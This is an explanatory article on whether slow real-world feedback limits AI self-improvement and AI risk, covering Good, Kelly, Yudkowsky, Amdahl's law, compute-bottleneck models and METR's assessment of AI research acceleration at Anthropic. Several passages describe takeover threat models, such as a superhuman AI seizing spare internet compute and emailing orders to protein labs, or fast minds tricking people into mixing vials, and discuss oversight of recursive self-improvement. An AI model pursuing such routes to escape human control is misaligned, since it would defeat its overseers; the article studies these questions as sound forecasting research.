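# Slow real-world feedback as a limit on AI progress and AI risk

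## The argument and where it came from

Most technologies improve through feedback loops, in which someone tries something, sees the result and uses it to do better. The loop time is how long it takes to get from an attempt to a usable result. A programmer learns within seconds whether a piece of code crashes, while a plant breeder waits a season for the crop and an oncologist waits years to see which patients survive.

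The pace of a project also depends on whether its steps are serial or parallel. Serial steps have to happen in order. For example, a doctor who raises a dose in stages has to see what each dose did before giving the next. Parallel steps can run at the same time, as when a laboratory tests fifty compounds in fifty dishes. More staff and money shorten parallel work but do little to speed up serial steps. The input that sets the pace of a process is its bottleneck, and adding more of the other inputs helps little.

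The argument from slow feedback holds that AI cannot improve explosively, or change the world explosively, because it has to learn from experiments, machines, markets and people, which take time to respond. Some writers add that this delay also protects people from AI. Opponents reply that the delay is short, that a capable enough system can work around it, or that it is absent in the dangerous cases.

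### Good's intelligence explosion

The forecast under dispute goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

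The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term.

Good's argument is a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it includes no estimate of how long each round would take. He guessed that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. He also expected designers of the first machine to proceed by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", which amounts to a feedback loop. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, so the passage leaves open whether experiments would still determine the pace of progress once machines did the designing.

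### Two essays from 2008

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacks a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later the parcels arrive, and their contents assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the assumption behind this scenario, that intelligence alone can solve problems.

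His objection is that experiments on living things take "calendar time". Results take at least days, and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He also argues that simulation would not remove the delay. A computer model of a cell might run much faster than the cell, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells, at the speed of real cells. He allows that AI would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly.

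Yudkowsky had made the opposite case four months earlier in a piece of fiction, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humanity plays the part of the fast mind. The average IQ is 140, and one night, stars across the galaxy start to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one binary digit per second. The flickering stops after six or seven weeks and about four million digits, which turn out to encode a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. Physicists use the time between pictures to work out what kind of universe could produce them, and by the fifth picture their predictions are almost exactly right. The senders think so slowly that half a billion human years pass in three of their days. By then, the humans have got onto the senders' internet and built machines in the senders' world.

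Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence his senses gave him. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He grants that there is a theoretical limit, since one more bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even within that limit, about 20 perfectly informative bits are enough to single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, because 2 to the 20th power is slightly more than a million. An ordinary photograph holds millions of bits.

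The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple passage is wrong or at least misleading. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would be considering relativity alongside Newton's theory. The two theories predict the same fall to any precision a webcam could record, so choosing between them requires an observation on which they differ. Yudkowsky's statement of the limit also includes the condition that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, which helps Kelly's case. However much film of apples a machine watches, it will learn almost nothing about what a new drug does to the liver.

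Even Yudkowsky's plot has a slow step. The humans solve the aliens' version of protein folding by thought, but then they have to send orders to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the vials. They can work at what the narrator calls "a reasonable speed" only after the first small machines have built better ones. Both writers therefore have the fast mind wait for the physical world, but they differ on how many times it must wait. Kelly expects "many generations of experiments" on living organisms before anything like immortality. Yudkowsky expects a handful of rounds of slow feedback, with the earliest used to make later rounds faster. Neither had measurements, and a parable cannot show how many experiments a real problem needs.

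### Three different claims

The argument has grown since 2008, and people who say that the real world will slow AI down may now mean any of these:

- AI systems need slow real-world data to learn.
- Research needs slow experiments, whoever does the thinking.
- Effects on society need slow deployment.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and those tests yielded better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever errors are costly and simulation is poor. They add that much of what organisations know is tacit knowledge,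 which people have not written down and often cannot fully state, so AI may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm. Narayanan wrote on a slide for a talk that "learning from the internet is over" and that "now AI needs to learn by doing."

The reply depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) presents both sides. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, concludes that much better learning algorithms are possible, and he expects automated researchers to find one quickly. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts it, partly because the records of practice such a system would learn from do not yet exist.

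The two camps disagree less about experiments. According to Transformer, both mostly accept that serial experiments would delay the transformation of the world even after a fully general AI existed. For example, finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years of watching people age. Narayanan also uses medicine as an example in his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*. He says that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that no laboratory can replace them "through purely computational processes". He takes this as a reason to doubt that recursive self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence.

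Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis centres on deployment. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is a high standard. They separate the development of new AI methods, the building of products on those methods, and the slow change in how people and institutions work, and they see a speed limit at each stage. Their main precedent is electrification. Its productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. For AI they cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now more than two years old, but the reasons for slow adoption are harder to dismiss. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Technologik,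 adds court cases, legal compliance, and integration with old computer systems.

Evidence for one of these claims may not affect the others. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects would hold even if AI methods could improve at any speed. In 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith noted on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while jobs and daily life looked much as before. The disproof counts against any general version of the claim about learning, because a proof doesn't require slow real-world feedback such as crash data or patient outcomes. The unchanged economy is what we would expect if the claim about deployment were true, but it is weak evidence because other explanations also fit. Smith discusses one of them, that intelligence brings diminishing returns. He also lists ways AI could still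 raise productivity a great deal, such as by recording how skilled workers do their jobs and learning from the recordings.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a framework that covers most of this ground. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), assumes an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what else it would need. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot, and in the same way an economy with abundant intelligence would run short of something else. He names five things:

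- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people respond at a fixed rate and many experiments have to come in sequence;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where theories are plentiful and accelerator results are scarce;
- intrinsic complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are;
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
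- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Scarce data and trial rules mostly lengthen the feedback loop, which effort can shorten again, whereas chaos and the speed of light impose limits that remain however long one waits.

Amodei argues that the other factors hold intelligence back at first, but that over time it "routes around" them, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or by improving the trial system. He therefore expects biology to accelerate greatly. He finds it implausible that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, and just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He says the key question is which limits give way, how fast, and in what order.

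### The arithmetic of waiting

A formula from computer engineering shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that a share *p* of a job can go faster, by a factor *s*, and the rest cannot. If the job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part plus *p*/*s* for the accelerated part. The overall speed-up is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a program's running time can be sped up by a factor *s*, the overall speedup *S* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. In Saylor Academy's teaching example, 95% of a program can go faster, so the whole program can run at most 20 times as fast.

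Suppose a research project lasts ten months, with six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments, so *p* is 0.6. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the six months shrink to 0.06 and the project takes 4.06 months, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Making the thinking even faster would gain almost nothing.

But suppose the four months were four successive one-month experiments, and better planning makes three of them unnecessary. Then 1.06 months remain, and the speed-up is about 9.4.

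| Speed of thought | Four months of waiting | One month of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10 months (1×) | 7 months (1.4×) |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 months (2.2×) | 1.6 months (6.3×) |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 months (2.5×) | 1.06 months (9.4×) |
| Unlimited | 4 months (2.5×) | 1 month (10×) |

Dropping three experiments helps a fast thinker far more than a slow one. The fast thinker would finish sooner even if dropping them took ten times as much thought. At 100 times the speed, 60 months of thought take 0.6 months, and the remaining experiment brings the total to 1.6 months. Running all four experiments at the same time would save as much waiting as dropping three, if none of them needed another's result. But no amount of planning can shorten the wait to find out whether patients are alive after five years.

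So the dispute is largely about whether the share of time spent waiting is fixed. Computer engineers have had a similar dispute. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that parallel processors could raise throughput by five to seven times at most. But he also noted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in ordinary computers, and that it was hard to foresee how.

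Two decades later Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of his programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The difference arose because people who get a bigger computer give it bigger problems. The parallel part of the work grows while the serial part stays about the same size, so the serial share shrinks.

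That precedent helps optimists about AI less than it might appear to, because Gustafson's machine did far more work in the same time rather than finishing a fixed job a thousand times sooner. A large population of AI researchers could likewise run many more projects each year without finishing any one trial sooner. Gustafson's way of counting is better for measuring the total output of science, while Amdahl's is better for working out how long a particular result will take.

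### From slow to safe

Kelly's essay does not support its closing reassurance, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax." He argued that a superhuman AI would not deliver immortality in its first week. Whether it could do serious harm in that week, or in its first year, depends on whether the harm requires the same slow experiments. A delay protects people only if the dangerous act requires the slow step, and if people notice the danger in time and can stop it. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and the length of clinical trials is not evidence for any of them.

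In their 2025 guide to understanding *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments are "largely different" and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument rests on barriers to adoption. The safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems through measures such as monitoring and fail-safes, without first solving alignment (the problem of giving the systems the aims people intend). The forty years it took to electrify factories has no bearing on this claim about control.

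Amodei accepts all five limits and is still afraid. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is the same powerful AI he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. One of the limits, human constraints, slows only an AI that respects laws and avoids hurting people. With an unaligned AI, he notes in the earlier essay, "we're back to talking about risks". Trial regulations, for example, delay only people who seek permission, such as a company that wants to sell a medicine.

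Many of the people most worried about AI would still welcome a delay because it would give people time to prepare, though its value depends on how they use that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said that moving his forecast a few years later felt like getting "a better prognosis from my doctor", but Transformer reports that he has since moved it 11 months earlier.

Narayanan has also described a case in which the protection could fail. In a note of September 2026, he called the human bottleneck in AI development "a good thing" and essential for staying in control, so long as people keep enough points of contact with the process to oversee it. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could undermine that oversight, and that it would be better to regulate this closed loop than to limit computing power. The loop would run mostly on computers that the laboratory already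 controls, but he still does not expect it to produce superintelligence, because the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory.

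## AI research inside the data centre

The argument from slow feedback should be weakest in AI research. Researchers write code, run it on their employer's chips and read the result on a screen, without waiting for a cell to divide or a patient to recover. Any delay comes mostly from the time the computation takes.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that changing one part of a training method would let models learn as much with less computing. She writes the code, trains several small models with the change and several without it, and compares their scores. If the gain holds in larger models, her colleagues include the change in the company's next large training run, which uses many chips for weeks or months. Then they test the finished model and get ideas for the next one from its failures.

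AI has sped up coding more than any other part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI, Claude, now writes much of it. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Choosing what to try has changed less. In its April 2026 description of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said the speed-up was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

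Researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments and train models. This differs from waiting for a clinical trial, because a laboratory with enough chips can run fifty small experiments at once and, up to a point, can finish a training run sooner by using more chips. Some work must still happen in sequence, since a researcher often needs one result before she can design the next experiment, and a flaw that appears only at full size takes a whole training run to discover. Even so, research compute limits progress more than calendar time does.

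In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. The result changes little if he assumes that coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes needlessly long code. In an earlier METR trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that lowers the factor to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

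That figure is for the researcher's own output. To estimate the pace of research as a whole, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in spring 2026, gives lower figures. Its best estimate was that 4 times the labour would give 1.75 times the progress, and that the actual increase in labour at the time was about 1.55 times.

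### How scarce chips could cap the pace

Greenblatt's rule of thumb has no upper limit. Ten thousand times the labour would give about 160 times the progress, even with no new chips. People who expect compute to stop a software intelligence explosion doubt that thinking can replace experiments to that extent. Economists have a more general formula for this kind of trade-off, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

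Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ (rho) is negative, σ is below 1 and the two are complements, so increasing one has limited effect without more of the other.

Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He sets ρ at −0.2, gives labour (L) and compute (K) equal weights of 0.5, and holds K at 1. As labour grows without limit, L to the power −0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5 from compute inside the brackets. Raising 0.5 to the power 1/(−0.2), or −5, gives 32. Even with an unlimited supply of researchers, software progress would therefore be at most 32 times faster than today unless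 compute also increased.

Applying the formula to other amounts of labour, with compute fixed and equal weights, gives these speeds:

| Cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 (elasticity 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | ρ = 0 (elasticity 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times today's | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 3.9× | 6× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000 times | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
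| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, because the labour term then shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a job in which only half the work can be sped up, and the ceiling is 2.

It is hard to know which column applies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would die out before improving efficiency tenfold. Economists' estimates of ρ elsewhere range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that range puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

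Even a ceiling of 32 would squeeze a year of progress into eleven or twelve days, at least to begin with. Researchers would then find that the easy ideas had gone. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the two effects together. They write the improvement of algorithms over time as

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the combined research effort from the substitution formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If it is above 1, each proportional improvement comes more easily than the last.

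Suppose AI can replace human researchers, so better algorithms mean more labour. If the elasticity is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on F, and growth can explode only if φ is above 1. But if φ is above 1, a fixed staff of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ be above 1, which they think is possible.

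### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from what companies bought. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise 1% relative to compute prices, and it is high when companies can easily replace researchers with compute. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contained 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

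The estimated elasticity depended heavily on how research compute was measured. When it was measured as a plain quantity of computing, the elasticity was 2.58, far above 1, so there would be no ceiling. When it was measured by how many experiments near the size of the company's largest models it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

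The answers differ because computing got cheaper while experiments got larger. Over those years the laboratories spent a rising share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to the cost of a researcher, so the laboratories seem to have been substituting compute for researchers. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

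Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. Their pay data also rely heavily on estimates, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The exercise does show that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

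### Why Davidson expects a weak limit

Davidson gives many reasons to think that compute will hold back AI research less than economists' estimates suggest. Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and he calls it "truly heroic" to apply the result to a ratio that rises many thousandfold. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers would think faster and become cleverer. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

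Over longer periods, economies also look more like the table's no-ceiling column, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could also stop unpromising experiments early, make every part of the software more efficient, or find routes to better AI that need few large experiments. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold. If he is right, ρ cannot be below about −0.3. His view is an intuition informed by conversations with researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

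Davidson also argues that laboratories need experiments, and that compute is only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. One objection is that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, so they need more compute as those models grow. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute over ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell a great deal, yet progress did not slow.

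That record is evidence against an elasticity near zero, because with perfect complements fewer experiments would have meant slower progress. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.8, since the laboratories were also hiring quickly. Whitfill and Wu argue that if researchers can reliably learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain that leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To keep escaping the limit, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

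Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference within that range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it seems to matter sooner. In the table, a thousand times the labour makes progress 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if ρ is 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite the compute limit, at 10% to 40%. By "software intelligence explosion" he means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) in under a year without more hardware.

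Epoch AI has since called for experiments to settle the matter. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group discovers, or test how often an improvement found in small models also works in large ones. But only a few companies could test ideas at the largest scale, because each test takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

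For a long time, the main evidence on how much AI speeds up research was people's reports on their own work. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. People are poor judges of this, as METR's trial in early 2025 showed. Open-source developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report also concluded that the company's staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

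For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

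METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and this range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval. METR says it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

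Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the doubling is a measurement error, because the low early scores made the later rise look steeper than it was.

Counting unreleased models makes it hard to argue that the pace of progress stayed the same apart from one jump, with Mythos. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone could argue this from the released models alone. Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private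 version of the same report it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

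METR guesses that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

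Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, pointing to the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI made the company's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more research compute for them. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, if AI doubled the labour and the company doubled its research compute to match, progress would be twice as fast, whereas doubling the labour alone would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. A speed-up that needs twice the chips is not software-only, and it can continue only as long as the supply of chips grows, even if one credits AI with making the extra chips worth buying.

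Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for the argument from slow feedback, but outsiders can check hardly any of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it did so, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

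We can infer little about the ceiling from the doubling, because the pessimistic and optimistic columns of the table barely differ at the speeds measured so far. They diverge only with far more AI labour than laboratories have now. With ρ at −0.4, progress could still become nearly six times faster than today on the same chips.

### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he thinks this feedback loop is much too weak to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. New ideas also get harder to find, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

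AI can speed up its own development without causing an explosion. Suppose each unit of progress yields AI good enough to add a fifth of a unit more. That fifth adds a twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. Progress becomes a quarter faster and then stays at that pace. It keeps accelerating only if each unit of progress adds at least one more.

One of Naam's arguments, published in September, was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings, published more than five weeks later, weaken that argument but don't refute it. A doubling of the pace in one year is a larger change than many observers expected. Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. But the doubling could be the start of an explosion or a step up to a faster steady pace, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic also added chips while its AI improved.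 Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's rule would alone raise research effort by about 60% a year.

Epoch's figures give Naam some support. Epoch estimated how much software efficiency rises when research effort doubles, and the results fell on both sides of the level a self-sustaining loop needs. These estimates leave out the compute limit. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and only labour grows, the returns fall to a third of the estimated values, all below that level. Epoch considers its data and model too weak to settle the question, so it wants experiments. Naam also calls for better data and says he could easily be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

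### When the human examples run out

AI research needs data as well as compute, and people wrote most of the data that models learn from. Davidson examines data as a limit in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He isn't worried about quantity, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. But he finds two limits that would slow self-improvement.

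He calls one of them a "paradigm tax". Today's models are good at AI research partly because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about the transformer, the design nearly all of them use. They need that many examples because they learn much less from each example than people do. If an AI invented something as important as the transformer, there would be no such mass of writing about the new technique, and a handful of papers by the inventor wouldn't replace it. AIs that had matched human researchers on existing methods could then fall behind them again on the new one.

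AIs tend to be worse at using a new technique when they have few examples to learn from. A laboratory can have AIs write a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written data than from human data. The laboratory can also work on learning methods that need fewer examples, which will remove the problem once they are good enough. Until then, it has to either generate the examples or avoid promising techniques that its AIs would struggle to use, and both slow it down.

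The other limit is data quality. Much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from better data, and so far laboratories have improved their data by bringing it closer to the standard of human experts. They filter out bad writing and hire skilled people to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AIs match the best experts, they will have no better human examples to copy. To improve further, they would have to think for a long time to produce a demonstration better than any they had seen, or build harder exercises for reinforcement learning.

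Davidson is confident that they could do this, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He adds that data in many areas are already close to expert level, and he thinks it plausible that progress there has not slowed. If so, the effect must be small.

Davidson expects both limits to delay a software intelligence explosion, but he would be surprised if together they made it take more than twice as long. He rules out a halt because, he argues, they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken twelve months, six months and three. If each takes 50% longer, they take eighteen months, nine and four and a half, and progress still accelerates. That depends on the multiplier, here 1.5, staying about the same. If it doubled at every step, each improvement would take as long as the last and progress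 would not accelerate. Davidson gives reasons to think the multiplier won't grow, but nobody can measure it before AIs start inventing techniques of that importance.

His confidence also applies only once AI can do about as much AI research alone as people can alone. He thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay that point. There are many good records of coding but few of research judgement, such as which experiment to run next and why. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly between tasks, laboratories may have to create training data for most parts of the job.

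Davidson also describes a more serious obstacle, which he classes as a compute limit. Some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs, so part of past software progress may have depended on runs getting larger. If training compute stayed constant, software progress might be only half as fast. That would halve the returns the loop depends on, and he writes that it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

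## Mathematics, software and computer intrusion: skills tested inside a computer

AI researchers have to wait for chips to train a model before they learn whether an idea worked. In mathematics and programming, feedback often comes much sooner because a computer can check the work directly. If slow feedback holds AI back, AI should have advanced fastest where feedback is fast. Mathematics, software and computer intrusion are good tests of this prediction.

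### AlphaZero's practice games

An automatic check is a program that scores an attempt without human input. One example is a program that applies the rules of chess to determine who won. Another is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run a piece of software and compare its output with the right answer.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It started with only the rules and played against itself, at first randomly. On each turn, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have alone. After each game, the program adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the winner, so both sides were slightly stronger in the next game.

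David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours. It could play about 1,360 games a second because 5,000 chips played different games at the same time. Someone who played eight games a day would need about 15,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero needed far more games than a human does to learn chess, but this hardly mattered when it could play them so quickly. It also had no trouble transferring what it learned, because it trained on exactly the same game it later played.

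### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians used to accept a proof once experts had read it, which could take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The referees eventually reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that rewrote the argument in a form a computer could check, and they finished in 2014.

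*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every step, so an AI system can write a proof, see where it fails and try again without involving a mathematician.

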